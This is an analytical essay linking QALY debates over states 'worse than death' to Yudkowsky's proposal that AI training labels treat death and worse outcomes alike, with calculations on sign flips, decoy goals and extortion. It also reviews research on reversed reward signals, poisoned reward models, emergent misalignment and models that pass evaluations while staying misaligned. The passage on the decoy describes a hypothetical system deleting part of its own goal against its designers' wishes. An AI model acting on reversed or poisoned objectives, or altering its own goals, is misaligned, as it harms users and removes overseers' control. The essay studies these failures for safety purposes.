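Some critics would welcome a scale on which no year of life counts as a loss. In *The QALY is ableist*, Schneider imagines a patient called Alice, whose health state the public values at −0.1. A new treatment would give her ten more years at no extra cost. The usual calculation values this gain at −1 QALY, implying that the health service should refuse the treatment even if Alice enjoys life and wants to live.

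Valuing Alice's state at −0.1 can also harm other patients. Bob and Claire have the same disease as Alice, but in states valued at 0.2 and 0.4. If the treatment costs an extra £38,000 per patient and adds ten years, it costs about £12,700 per QALY for Bob and Claire, well under a limit of £20,000. Including Alice lowers the average value and raises the cost to about £22,800 per QALY, so all three lose the treatment. If Alice's state were valued at 0, the treatment would cost £19,000 per QALY and all three would get it.

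Schneider accepts that people can consider a state worse than death for themselves, but objects to using their answers to decide whether someone else's life is worth extending, which the interviewers never asked about. Under the 1993 British values, about 1.5% of adults in England live in a health state worse than dead. But when about 45,000 Swedes valued their own current health by time trade-off, even the worst 3L state had a value of 0.34, where 0 is dead.

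People who adapt to illness may have lowered their expectations, so their high values could understate how much they would gain from a cure. Schneider finds it implausible that this justifies telling people who value their lives that they would be better off dead. The people in the worst states are also the least able to answer a survey, so 0.34 may be too high. Removing negative values can also harm patients, because it reduces the measured benefit of curing them. If the worst state in the 1993 set were valued at 0, curing someone of it for a year would gain only 1 QALY instead of 1.59.

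Serious illness does not by itself make people rate bad states more highly. *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, from CHIBE, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a study published in 2016 by Rubin, Buehler and Halpern. They asked 180 seriously ill patients at the university's hospital to compare several conditions with death. Large shares of the patients rated being incontinent, depending on a breathing machine, being unable to leave bed and being constantly confused as equal to or worse than death.

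Most of these patients did not have the conditions they were rating. Rubin and colleagues warn that people who think about a single problem overestimate how much it would affect their lives, and may adapt to things they once considered intolerable. The Swedes were describing their own lives, so whether people have experienced a state may matter more than whether they are patients. The American study also used a coarse scale, with three steps above death but only one below, so it can't show whether the patients thought constant confusion was slightly worse than death or far worse.

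### An anchor for AI preference data

To learn which outcomes people consider worse than death, a developer would first have to ask annotators to compare outcomes. Annotators usually compare answers, and an answer about death may score low only because it was rude or wrong. The dataset would need to include death as an item, compared directly with outcomes that people might consider better or worse. It would also need a second fixed outcome, such as a year of ordinary good health, because otherwise the distances between outcomes on the scale would depend on how consistently the annotators chose.

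The item would have to specify whose death it is and how long the alternative lasts. The answers about a ten-year-old child show how much it matters who dies, and choosing between death and a minute of torture is different from choosing between death and a decade of it. Some comparisons should vary the time or the risk, so that annotators who never choose death can still show how bad they think an outcome is. Their refusals to choose death need a separate code, because otherwise recruiting more religious annotators could shift every outcome relative to death without anyone noticing.

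If death and everything worse shared one label, the developer would not have to measure how far below death any outcome falls, but would still have to decide which outcomes get the label. That boundary moved a lot between wordings. If a majority vote decided, the invented state that 30% of people call worse than dead would be "bad" with the lead-time wording and "not bad" with the other five. People would probably agree about prolonged torture under any wording. The doubtful cases would mostly be severe illnesses and disabilities, and a label based on healthy people's guesses could teach a system that the lives of people like Alice are no better than death.

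## Yudkowsky's proposal to label death and worse outcomes alike

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed putting a floor under an AI's values as a safety measure. He argued in 2017 that developers should keep a powerful AI as far as they can from any design that could produce a "fate worse than death" (*Separation from hyperexistential risk*, on Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and AI safety). One way to do this would be for the people who label training examples to give death and everything worse the same "bad" label. Yudkowsky spends only a few sentences on this idea and doesn't calculate what a system that works as intended would lose by it.

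### One minus sign away

The argument starts with a thought experiment in which developers have somehow written down everything humans value as a function V, which gives each possible state of the world a number, and have built an AI that makes V as high as it can. A program that makes V as low as possible would need nearly all the same parts: a model of the world, a way of making plans, and V itself. Suppose the possible outcomes are a good life (1), death (0) and something terrible (−5). The intended program pursues the good life. If a minus sign is put in front of V, the terrible outcome gets the highest score, 5, and the program pursues that instead. Such a *sign flip* could come from a single wrong bit in the computer's memory or a careless line of code. A coding error has already reversed the training signal of a language model.

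An AI whose goal has nothing to do with human values would be lethal, but it would not aim at suffering. The usual example is an AI that kills everyone by turning the universe into paperclips. Yudkowsky calls the risk of anything worse than that a hyperexistential risk. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a similar distinction in a mathematical model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Typically, an agent that maximises an arbitrary function produces an outcome worth close to zero to its designer, because most possible outcomes are worth little. An agent that maximises the negative of the designer's preferences does far worse. They offer this as a remark, and their theorems are about worthless outcomes rather than reversed goals.

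Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that whole civilisations can face something worse than extinction. As part of their evidence, they cite the American hospital survey by Rubin, Buehler and Halpern, and write that a majority of the patients considered conditions such as incontinence worse than death. But the survey counted answers of "equal to death" and "worse than death" together, so the combined figure doesn't show how many patients considered a condition worse than death.

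Threats are the other danger. Suppose an extortionist can replace the good life with another outcome. Threatening death puts 1 unit of value at stake, and threatening the terrible outcome puts 6 at stake. A system that maximises V and gives in to threats would concede up to six times as much to avoid the terrible outcome as to avoid death. The extortionist can tell from the system's values which threat works best. If a threat fails, the extortionist may carry it out, so the terrible outcome could happen even though nobody wanted it for its own sake.

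Yudkowsky doesn't think that developers can get as far from ordinary extinction. Any AI powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that would destroy it, so developers have to focus on preventing errors. Similarly, a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is close to one that gives −34, and engineers handle this by building calculators carefully. Fates worse than death seem easier to avoid because far fewer goals lead to them. Most simple goals would lead an AI to kill everyone, but it would keep people alive in agony only if its goal specifically favored that outcome.

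Sotala and Gloor give reasons to doubt that the target is so small. An AI might build worker programs that feel pain because pain is an efficient way to control them. It might also run detailed simulations of humans to study their psychology, and make the simulated people suffer. In both cases the AI only has to be unconcerned about suffering, and needs no description of the worst outcome. Leaving the worst outcomes out of an AI's values would not prevent such cases, and could make them more likely by removing a reason to avoid them.

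### Why a decoy would not last

A developer might try to keep V and make something harmless the worst outcome. The system would then maximise

U = V + W

where W gives an extremely low score to some invented event. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper with one particular long number written on it. After a sign flip, the system would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. An extortionist would threaten to write the number instead of threatening to hurt anyone.

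However, the system would have a reason to delete W. Nobody would write that number on a piece of paper unless W made it important, so a system that plans ahead can see that the best way to prevent the event is to leave W out of its next version.

Suppose the pieces of paper score −6, just below the real terrible outcome at −5, and there is a 1% chance that the next version of the system suffers a sign flip. If that version still has W, the flip leads to the pieces of paper, and the current system calculates an expected loss of 0.01 × 6 = 0.06. Without W, the flip leads to the terrible outcome, and the expected loss is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. The current system scores both possibilities with U, so it prefers to remove the decoy, although people would much prefer to keep it. The decoy has to score lower than anything real to attract a reversed system, but that low score also gives the current system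 a reason to remove it.

Yudkowsky considers a second patch, in which W names an event that people don't care about but that would sometimes happen anyway. Removing W would no longer prevent the event, so the system would have some reason to keep it. The developers would then have to choose W's weight carefully, because if preventing the event counted for too much, the system would spend all its effort on that and neglect V.

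Even a stable decoy protects only against some errors. If the flip affects V alone, the system maximises −V + W. The terrible outcome then scores 5 and the pieces of paper still score −6, so the decoy makes no difference.

### The single label

Yudkowsky's preferred solution is to leave the worst outcomes out of the system's goals. It is meant for an early *Task AGI*, a very capable AI that carries out limited jobs for its operators instead of pursuing human values in general. Such a system would avoid all effects on the world except those its operators had approved, so it would avoid terrible effects without needing a description of which ones are worst. If the sign of its goals were then flipped, the system would pursue nothing worse than paperclips.

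Developers should therefore not train early systems to learn all human values (V), because a system that has learned all of V can also work out where V is lowest. Yudkowsky allows a possible exception for learning from labelled examples, provided the labellers don't try to distinguish between outcomes within "dead or worse". Bad fates that are better than death would share another label, marking them as things the system should notice and describe to its operators. Yudkowsky warns that some errors might still lead the system back to V. A language model can also learn a great deal about torture from its training text, however outcomes are labelled.

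The part of the proposal that concerns death can be written as a formula. If death is at 0, the coarse value of an outcome is

C = max(V, 0)

so everything below death gets exactly 0. Yang and colleagues also merged the negative answers in their health surveys, but their model could still estimate values below 0. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the system should not make that estimate.

Annotators would have to compare death with worse outcomes, such as torture, and mark each pair as a tie. Leaving these pairs out of the training data would not be enough, because the Bradley–Terry model gives two outcomes the same score only if something in the data makes them equal. Without the ties, the reward model could still put any distance between the scores for death and torture, depending on what it has learned from other examples.

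### What the label does to a decision

Suppose the system has to choose between two plans. Plan A has a 60% chance of the good outcome and a 40% chance of the terrible one. Plan B has a 50% chance of the good outcome and a 50% chance of death. The table compares the plans using the original values, the coarse label and two possible floors.

| Values used | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
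| Original values (1, 0, −5) | 0.6 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4 | 0.5 | B |
| Coarse label (1, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| Floor at −1 (1, 0, −1) | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.5 | B |
| Floor at −0.25 (1, 0, −0.25) | 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.5 | tie |

With the coarse label, the system accepts a 40% chance of something terrible to raise the chance of the good outcome by ten percentage points. The composite time trade-off's floor of −1 is enough to correct the decision, but the floor of −0.25 that Richardson and Hawthorne defended gives the two plans equal expected value.

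A floor at −1 won't always help. Consider a third plan with a 70% chance of the good outcome, a 20% chance of death and a 10% chance of the terrible outcome. Its original value is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, well below plan B. With the floor it is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so the system chooses it over B. With a floor, the less likely the terrible outcome is, the smaller the gain elsewhere needed to outweigh it.

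Restoring some of the distinction also restores some of the danger. After a sign flip, the three outcomes score as follows:

| Values before the flip | Good life | Death | Terrible outcome | What the reversed system seeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | 0 | 5 | the terrible outcome |
| Floor at −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | anything at −1 or lower |
| Coarse label | −1 | 0 | 0 | death or anything worse |

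With the floor, the reversed system prefers something worse than death, but it has no reason to look for the very worst. The coarse label makes it indifferent between people dying and suffering something worse. This is better than seeking the worse outcome, but the label doesn't make the system avoid it. Killing people will often be easier than keeping them alive in agony, and Yudkowsky's argument relies on this. But if the system had any use for living people, for example as experimental subjects, the label would give it no reason to spare them that agony.

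### How likely a sign flip has to be

A developer who gives death and worse outcomes the same label accepts worse decisions from a working system in return for a better result if the system is ever reversed. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often each situation arises.

Let p be the chance of a sign flip during the system's working life. After a flip, a system with the original values brings about the terrible outcome, valued at −5. A system with the coarse label usually brings about death, valued at 0, but with probability s it still brings about the terrible outcome. If a flip occurs, the coarse label therefore raises the expected value by 5 × (1 − s).

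Without a flip, the label does no harm until the system faces a decision in which the difference between death and something worse matters. Let q be the chance that it faces one such decision, and suppose it is the choice between plans A and B. The system picks A, worth −1.4, instead of B, worth 0.5, and loses 1.9. The label is worth having if

p × 5 × (1 − s) > (1 − p) × q × 1.9

which is the same as

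p / (1 − p) > 0.38 × q / (1 − s)

The table gives the lowest probability of a flip at which the label pays.

| Chance of facing the decision (q) | Reversed system always kills (s = 0) | Terrible outcome half the time (s = 0.5) | Terrible outcome nine times in ten (s = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 264 | 1 in 133 | 1 in 27 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 26,300 | about 1 in 13,200 | about 1 in 2,600 |

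So if the decision is rare and a reversed system would almost always kill rather than do something worse, a small risk of a flip is enough to justify the label. The relevant risk, p, is the one that remains after the developers have added protections that don't worsen the working system's decisions, such as error-correcting memory and tests that would catch a reversed system early.

The calculation also assumes that a reversed system can bring about the terrible outcome with certainty. If it too could only choose between plans A and B, it would pick A with the original values and B with the coarse label. The label would then improve the result by 1.9 after a flip and worsen it by the same amount without one, so it would help on average only if a flip were more likely than not. Yudkowsky's case therefore depends on a powerful reversed system searching the whole world for the terrible outcome,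 while a working system only occasionally faces a choice like the one between A and B.

That asymmetry is weaker than it looks, because a capable working system also searches for plans. If it scores thousands of plans with the coarse label, it will choose one with a high risk of something terrible whenever that plan offers slightly more of the good outcome than the others, even when there is no emergency. The value of q therefore depends on how freely the system can plan. It might be tiny for a system that carries out steps its operators have approved, and close to 1 for one that runs a hospital system or a war.

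### Extinction, a dying patient and the comparison with pain

Readers raised several objections in comments on Yudkowsky's argument. One reader objected that a system forced to choose between extinction and something worse would have no preference between them. The reader accepted that how much this matters depends on the probability of such a choice, q in the calculation above.

The same reader mentions a severely ill person begging to die. A system with the coarse label would refuse, because there is always some chance that the person will come to enjoy life again. Suppose the patient's condition is worth −5 and there is a 1% chance of recovery to a life worth 1. On the original values, staying alive is worth 0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 5 = −4.94, far worse than death. On the coarse values, it is worth 0.01, slightly better than death. The system would have a reason to keep the patient alive however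 small the chance of recovery, so it would actively work against the patient's wishes.

The same refusal could protect other patients, such as Schneider's Alice, who enjoys life in a state that the public values below 0. The coarse label would stop a system from counting additional years of her life as a loss. The two cases differ in what the patients want, which the label leaves out. The best reply to the objection is that an AI of this kind should not make the decision at all. The patient and the doctors can deal with a request to die under the law, and the AI can give them information without having a goal that favours either answer.

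Another reader doubts that a system could learn what people value without learning what they hate. Finding out whether someone values being free of pain requires comparing it with being in pain. This is a serious objection to any attempt to keep V out of the system completely. Suppose a reward model has learned scores of 0.9 for no pain, 0.6 for moderate pain and 0.2 for severe pain. Those three examples already show which direction is worse. The coarse label is meant to stop the scores at 0, but a small error in what the model has learned could continue the trend below 0.

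Part of the objection can be answered, because comparisons between outcomes better than death don't by themselves determine how far below death torture lies, just as choices between living states in a health survey don't determine where death falls on the scale. A model may guess the distance, but the data don't contain it. The reader also asks whether the learner is supposed never to produce the information or just not to store it, and whether this is an open problem. It seems to be, since Yudkowsky mentions errors that could lead back to V.

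Limiting the proposal to narrow systems answers most of the remaining objections. Yudkowsky suggested that an early system should work inside limits set by its operators, not that a system should use coarse values to run the world. Marklund and colleagues provide some independent support for such limits. They prove that, under their assumptions, a very capable agent with a fixed goal based on outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what is good. An agent with suitably limited abilities can still be useful with much less. The coarse label removes information, so it can only make it harder to give a very capable agent a safe goal, but a limited agent may not need the missing information.

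The operators could also distinguish death from worse outcomes themselves. They would need more than the label, because plan A would still look better if the system reported only a 40% chance of a "bad" result for A and a 50% chance for plan B. The system would have to describe what would happen to people under each plan, without scoring it, and let the operators decide. It would then need to know how death and torture differ, even though the difference played no part in its goals. This review would correct the choice between A and B only if the descriptions were accurate and the operators had time to read them.

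### Does hiding the worst outcome stop the threat?

The label reduces how much an extortionist can demand. Suppose someone threatens to create a 10% chance of turning an otherwise certain good outcome into the terrible one. A system with the original values that gives in to threats would give up as much as 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 in utility to prevent this. A system with the coarse label would give up at most 0.1, the same as for a 10% chance of death. An extortionist who knows this gains nothing by threatening the terrible outcome instead of death, especially if it is harder to bring about.

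Sotala and Gloor agree that Yudkowsky's approach would reduce the risk from extortion. They also warn against the opposite design, an AI that falls back on reducing suffering if its main goal fails. If several very powerful AIs existed, the others could create suffering to force this AI to do what they wanted.

But the label deters only extortionists who know about it. Someone who assumes that the system has ordinary human values might threaten something terrible, get no response and carry out the threat. An extortionist could also ignore the system and threaten its operators, who care a great deal about the difference between death and torture. Leaving that distinction to human overseers was the best answer to the objections about plan A and the dying patient, but it also leaves the overseers open to threats.

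The label also weakens the system's defences. Suppose a group of hostages will certainly die, and their captor threatens to torture them first. The system could prevent the torture by locking a door, with almost no effort. Under the coarse values, the hostages' fate scores 0 either way, so the system has no reason to lock the door. The label removes its reason to protect the hostages from torture along with its willingness to pay a ransom. A system that distinguishes between the two outcomes but refuses to give in to extortion would do better in this case. Yudkowsky's argument is for developers who are not sure that their system would refuse.

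Another line of research tries to redirect threats instead. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018), Baumann suggested that an agent add a "meaningless" goal to its existing goals. If the agent cares as much about preventing someone from burning their own money as it does about protecting people, an extortionist can threaten to burn the money. If the agent refuses and the extortionist follows through, the money burns and nobody gets hurt. The agent still cares about the worst outcomes, so unlike a system with the coarse label, it would take precautions against them, such as locking a door.

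Such a *surrogate goal* is close to Yudkowsky's decoy, but it doesn't have to score lower than every real outcome. If the agent treats burning the money as exactly as bad as the terrible outcome, it has no reason to delete the goal to avoid a larger loss. The extortionist then needs another reason to target the money, such as that burning it causes less outrage than hurting people.

The surrogate goal should attract the threats without making the agent more profitable to threaten. This balance is hard to get right when the extortionist and the agent know different things. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) examines the problem using a mathematical model in which only the extortionist knows how much carrying out each threat would hurt them, for example by damaging their reputation. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, also by Baumann, lists private information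 as one of two main obstacles to the idea.

In an invented example, an agent would pay 10 to stop either a threat to burn money or a threat to hurt people. For one extortionist, threatening the money costs 1 less than threatening people, so they already choose the money. For another, it costs 2 more, so they would switch to the money only if the agent were willing to pay more than 12 to protect it. But the agent can't tell the two apart, so it would pay both of them more, which would make extortion more attractive to everyone. Paying the same for both threats avoids this but leaves people exposed to the second extortionist.

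Surrogate goals make a carried-out threat less harmful if the extortionist accepts the substitute. The coarse label instead gives extortionists who know about it less to gain from terrible threats. Neither approach stops someone who wants to hurt people regardless of what they gain, and a system using the coarse label would work no harder to prevent torture than to prevent death.

### Rules about acts

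AI companies do treat some very bad things alike, but in rules about what their models may do. In 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which describes the values and behaviour it wants them to have and which it uses in training. Most of it explains reasons and asks for judgement, but it also contains a short list of "hard constraints", things Claude should never do, such as giving significant help to an attack with biological weapons. Anthropic sees fixed rules as more predictable and easier to test, but warns that they can work badly in unforeseen situations.

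OpenAI sets similar limits in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version lists "critical and high severity harms" that the models should never facilitate, including genocide, torture, forced labour, terrorism, child abuse, mass surveillance and the creation of cyber, biological or nuclear weapons (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with an earlier one and found the red lines unchanged. The new version names five values, including minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

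Like the coarse label, these rules don't rank what they forbid. A model that follows them doesn't have to decide whether genocide is worse than torture before refusing to help with either. But the rules draw the boundary in a different place. Mass surveillance is on OpenAI's list, although most people would probably prefer living under it to dying. Many terrible illnesses are not on the list because they are not things a model does.

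More importantly, the rules apply to acts, whereas Yudkowsky's label applies to outcomes. Marklund and colleagues call goals about acts deontological and goals about outcomes consequentialist. If plan A required the model to help build a biological weapon, a hard constraint would rule it out even if it had the higher expected value. If the 40% risk came from an accident or from someone else's decision, the constraint might not apply, and the model would have to compare the plans in some other way. The October 2025 Model Spec also made inaction the default when its highest-level rules conflicted. A system that maximises coarse values has no such default and will choose whichever plan scores higher.

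A rule against torture also has to mention torture, so it shows the system the worst outcomes, which Yudkowsky wanted to hide. The effect of an error depends on how the developers use the rule. If the model reads it as an instruction and the instruction is lost, torture is no longer forbidden, but the model has no new reason to pursue it. If the developers train the model with a penalty for breaking the rule, a sign flip turns the penalty into a reward, and the model learns to do what the rule forbids.

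Both companies are also moving away from the advice that early systems should not try to learn human values in general. Anthropic wants Claude to be good and wise as well as safe. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity was its own goal and not one for its models to pursue autonomously, which is close to Yudkowsky's idea of a system that carries out limited tasks. Yet OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October, argues that more capable models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. A model with that understanding can recognise that torture is worse than death and use this to protect people in such situations, but it also has the knowledge that Yudkowsky wanted to keep out of a system's goals.

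## Cases in which a training signal was reversed

Yudkowsky claimed that a system built for good outcomes is one minus sign away from a system that seeks the worst ones. In 2017 this was a thought experiment, but in 2019 a programming error at OpenAI produced a small real case. Researchers have since reversed training signals on purpose, and their results vary more than the thought experiment suggests.

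### The overnight bug

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. Labellers saw four continuations at a time and picked the most positive and happy one. About 5,000 choices were enough to train a reward model, and GPT-2 then learned to write continuations that the reward model scored highly.

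A language model that pursues the score alone soon writes gibberish that happens to score well. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score r:

R = r − β × log(π / ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a text, ρ is the probability that the original model assigned to it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is large for text that the original model would almost never have produced, which keeps the writing fluent.

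While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually produce incoherent text, because reversing the whole formula turns the penalty into a bonus for unnatural writing. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the penalty ended up the right way round and only r stayed reversed. Some invented numbers show the difference:

| Continuation | Score r | Penalty | Intended (r − penalty) | Everything reversed (−r + penalty) | Only r reversed (−r − penalty) |
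|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and fluent | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Obscene and fluent | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 10 | −11 | 11 | −9 |

The intended formula favours the cheerful text, a complete reversal favours gibberish, and the actual bug favours fluent obscenity.

Obscenity scored so low because labellers were instructed to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and never choose it, even if it was cheerful. When a text loses every comparison, each loss lowers its score, much as death's score falls without limit among people who never choose it. The reversed model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage was.

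The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only once training had finished. The labellers had no way to stop it and could only pick the best of four continuations, even if all four were obscene. Honest answers could make the problem worse, because they taught the reward model more precisely which text to rank last, and the reversed signal rewarded that text. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving labellers a way to halt training, like the cord that Toyota's workers can pull to stop the production line.

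### When the minus sign does something else

The same reversal can work outside language. In 2022, researchers at a drug-discovery company showed that reversing their model's penalty for toxicity made it search for toxic molecules.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes an experiment that rewarded models for wrong answers in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B became more accurate on a standard test, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct eventually got worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that random rewards also raised the Qwen model's accuracy, by 21.4 percentage points compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

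The model may have memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could fill in the rest for 54.6% of them, while a Llama model managed 3.8%. Other researchers think the training algorithm amplified a useful habit the model already had, and the question is still open. Either way, a reversed reward doesn't reliably produce the opposite behaviour. The bug could train GPT-2 towards obscene text because GPT-2 could already write it and its reward model could already recognise it.

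### A thousand pairs of bad advice

The 2019 bug reversed how the training program used the reward model's scores but left the model itself unchanged. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) reversed the reward models themselves. They used two publicly downloadable models, built from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which their developers had trained on 26 million preference pairs.

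Puri and Prakash had an AI model write questions, each with one sound answer and one harmful answer of similar length and caution. In one example, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure. The sound answer is to see a doctor that day, and the harmful one is that there is usually no need to rush to hospital. They labelled the harmful answer as the better one, then fine-tuned (further trained) each reward model on 1,000 such pairs, either all medical or all financial.

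They then tested the reward models on 799 pairs from eight fields, including law, sport and home safety. A different AI had written these pairs, so the models could not succeed by recognising the first AI's style. Before fine-tuning, neither model preferred the harmful answer in any pair, but afterwards they preferred it in 88–96% of pairs.

Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language models on the same data, either to copy the harmful answers or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. The table shows how often each model favoured the harmful answer in the test.

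| Model tested | Llama, medical data | Llama, financial data | Qwen, medical data | Qwen, financial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model before training | 24.8% | 24.8% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Language model after copying | 54.2% | 56.1% | 46.3% | 47.4% |
| Language model after DPO | 66.8% | 71.2% | 30.0% | 30.9% |
| Reward model after training | 87.6% | 95.5% | 91.5% | 95.7% |

The reward models changed far more than the language models, but the comparison isn't exact because reward models are built to score answers, whereas for the language models Puri and Prakash had to compare the probabilities of the words in each answer. When the Llama language model trained by DPO wrote its own answers to general questions, none of the 800 answers were misaligned.

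The reversal also had limits. On pairs written for eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the reward models preferred the harmful answer in 17–51% of cases. On the safety part of a standard benchmark, their accuracy fell by 7 to 12 percentage points but remained at least 82%. They had apparently learned to prefer plausible bad advice rather than harm in general. Puri and Prakash did not train a language model against a reversed reward model, so the harm that such training would cause in practice is an inference. Most of their results come from single training runs, and both reward models come from the same laboratory.

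### One degree from the boundary

A reward model represents each answer as a list of thousands of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow. The last part of the model is another arrow, and the score is

r = (length of one arrow) × (length of the other) × cos(angle between them)

An angle below 90° gives a positive score and an angle above 90° a negative one. The fine-tuning hardly changed the lengths or the direction of the last arrow, so the scores depended on the angles of the answers. Here are the averages for the Llama reward model, with scores calculated from the paper's angles and lengths:

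| Fine-tuning | Sound answers | Harmful answers | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9°, score 30 | 92.8°, score −7 | sound ahead by 37 |
| Prefer the politer of two sound answers | 89.9°, score 0.1 | 91.1°, score −2.9 | sound ahead by 3.0 |
| Prefer harmful medical advice | 90.0°, score 0.0 | 89.0°, score 2.6 | harmful ahead by 2.6 |

The middle row shows a control experiment in which Puri and Prakash took 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers and labelled the politer answer in each pair as better. This harmless training removed more than nine tenths of the difference in angle between sound and harmful answers. Training on harmful answers also shrank the difference, but it moved the angle of the harmful answers past that of the sound ones. After 10 of 63 training steps, the difference had already shrunk by 60–70%, but the models still preferred harm in at most 8% of pairs.

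The control models preferred the harmful answer in 7–10% of pairs, and in 19% when training could change all of the Llama model's weights. Politeness may not be the only cause, because the politer answers were also longer and vaguer, and the harmful answers in the test tended to be reassuring too.

This gives some support to Yudkowsky's picture of neighbouring designs. After brief training on something harmless, preferring sound advice and preferring harmful advice were about two degrees apart. But it still took deliberately reversed data to move a model from one to the other. Puri and Prakash also haven't shown that the angle has to narrow for this to happen, since the language models trained by DPO moved towards harm while their angles grew wider.

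### From insecure code to a bad character

Fine-tuning can also change much more than it was meant to. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a result they called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the rate of such answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the code alone didn't cause it.

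The best-known explanation comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, each linked to some kind of content. One feature responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits.

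Researchers also made o3-mini, a reasoning model, broadly misaligned in several fields by training it with an automatic grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. Flipping the sign of a reward for accuracy would have a similar effect on training, so that single error could change a model's general character.

Later work partly supports this explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models and traced them to stories about villains and domination. Nadaf extracted persona directions from a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking them during the fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself.

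Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They measured how close each test question was to the training data inside the original model, and found that closer questions got more evil answers (the average correlation between distance and evil was −0.73). Models simply told to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or the reverse, cut misalignment by about half. This counts against a complete switch of persona, but a persona that shows more strongly near the training data would fit both sets of results. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested.

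The effect also doesn't appear in every model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their runs. Models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more. This might mean that good behaviour is easy to reverse, but Schreiber and Goldstein warn that those models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

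Recovery can be just as quick. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misalignment from a GPT-4o model with 120 examples of secure code. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls the link between different kinds of good behaviour minor good news, because training a weak AI to behave well in one respect may improve it in others. It argues that this is unlikely to help with superintelligence, because the model's idea of goodness may be wrong and may not be what drives its behaviour.

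### How soon anyone would notice

Anyone who read GPT-2's output would have seen the problem immediately. The reversed reward models are harder to catch because their overall benchmark scores fell by only about 3 to 5 percentage points, and the two reversed Llama models still scored higher than the unmodified Qwen model. The benchmark counts how often a model ranks the right answer first, so it also did not reflect the collapse in the size of the scores the models gave to answers. A developer who tracked the gap between the scores for sound and harmful answers would have seen it shrink within the first ten steps.

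Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment appeared only after the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. Stopping early therefore avoided it with little loss of coding ability, provided that someone was testing during training. Wang and colleagues found an earlier warning sign inside the model. Their persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment tests still detected no misalignment.

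Passing those tests does not prove that a model is aligned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations looked aligned in the standard evaluation. The models still gave misaligned answers when their instructions mentioned coding, and did so more often when insecure code made up more of the mixture.

### Would coarser labels have helped?

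The three kinds of failure have different causes, so a coarse label would affect them differently. For a flipped number like the one in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues' formula makes it possible to work out an answer. The ideal result of their training is a model that writes each text with a probability proportional to

ρ × e^(r/β)

After the flip, r becomes −r. Suppose ordinary text scores 0, obscene text −3 and approving descriptions of torture −5, and β is 0.5. If one label covers both kinds of bad text, both score −3.

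| Text | Original model | After a flip, separate scores | After a flip, one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 4% | 20% |
| Obscene | 0.9% | 14% | 72% |
| Approving of torture | 0.1% | 83% | 8% |

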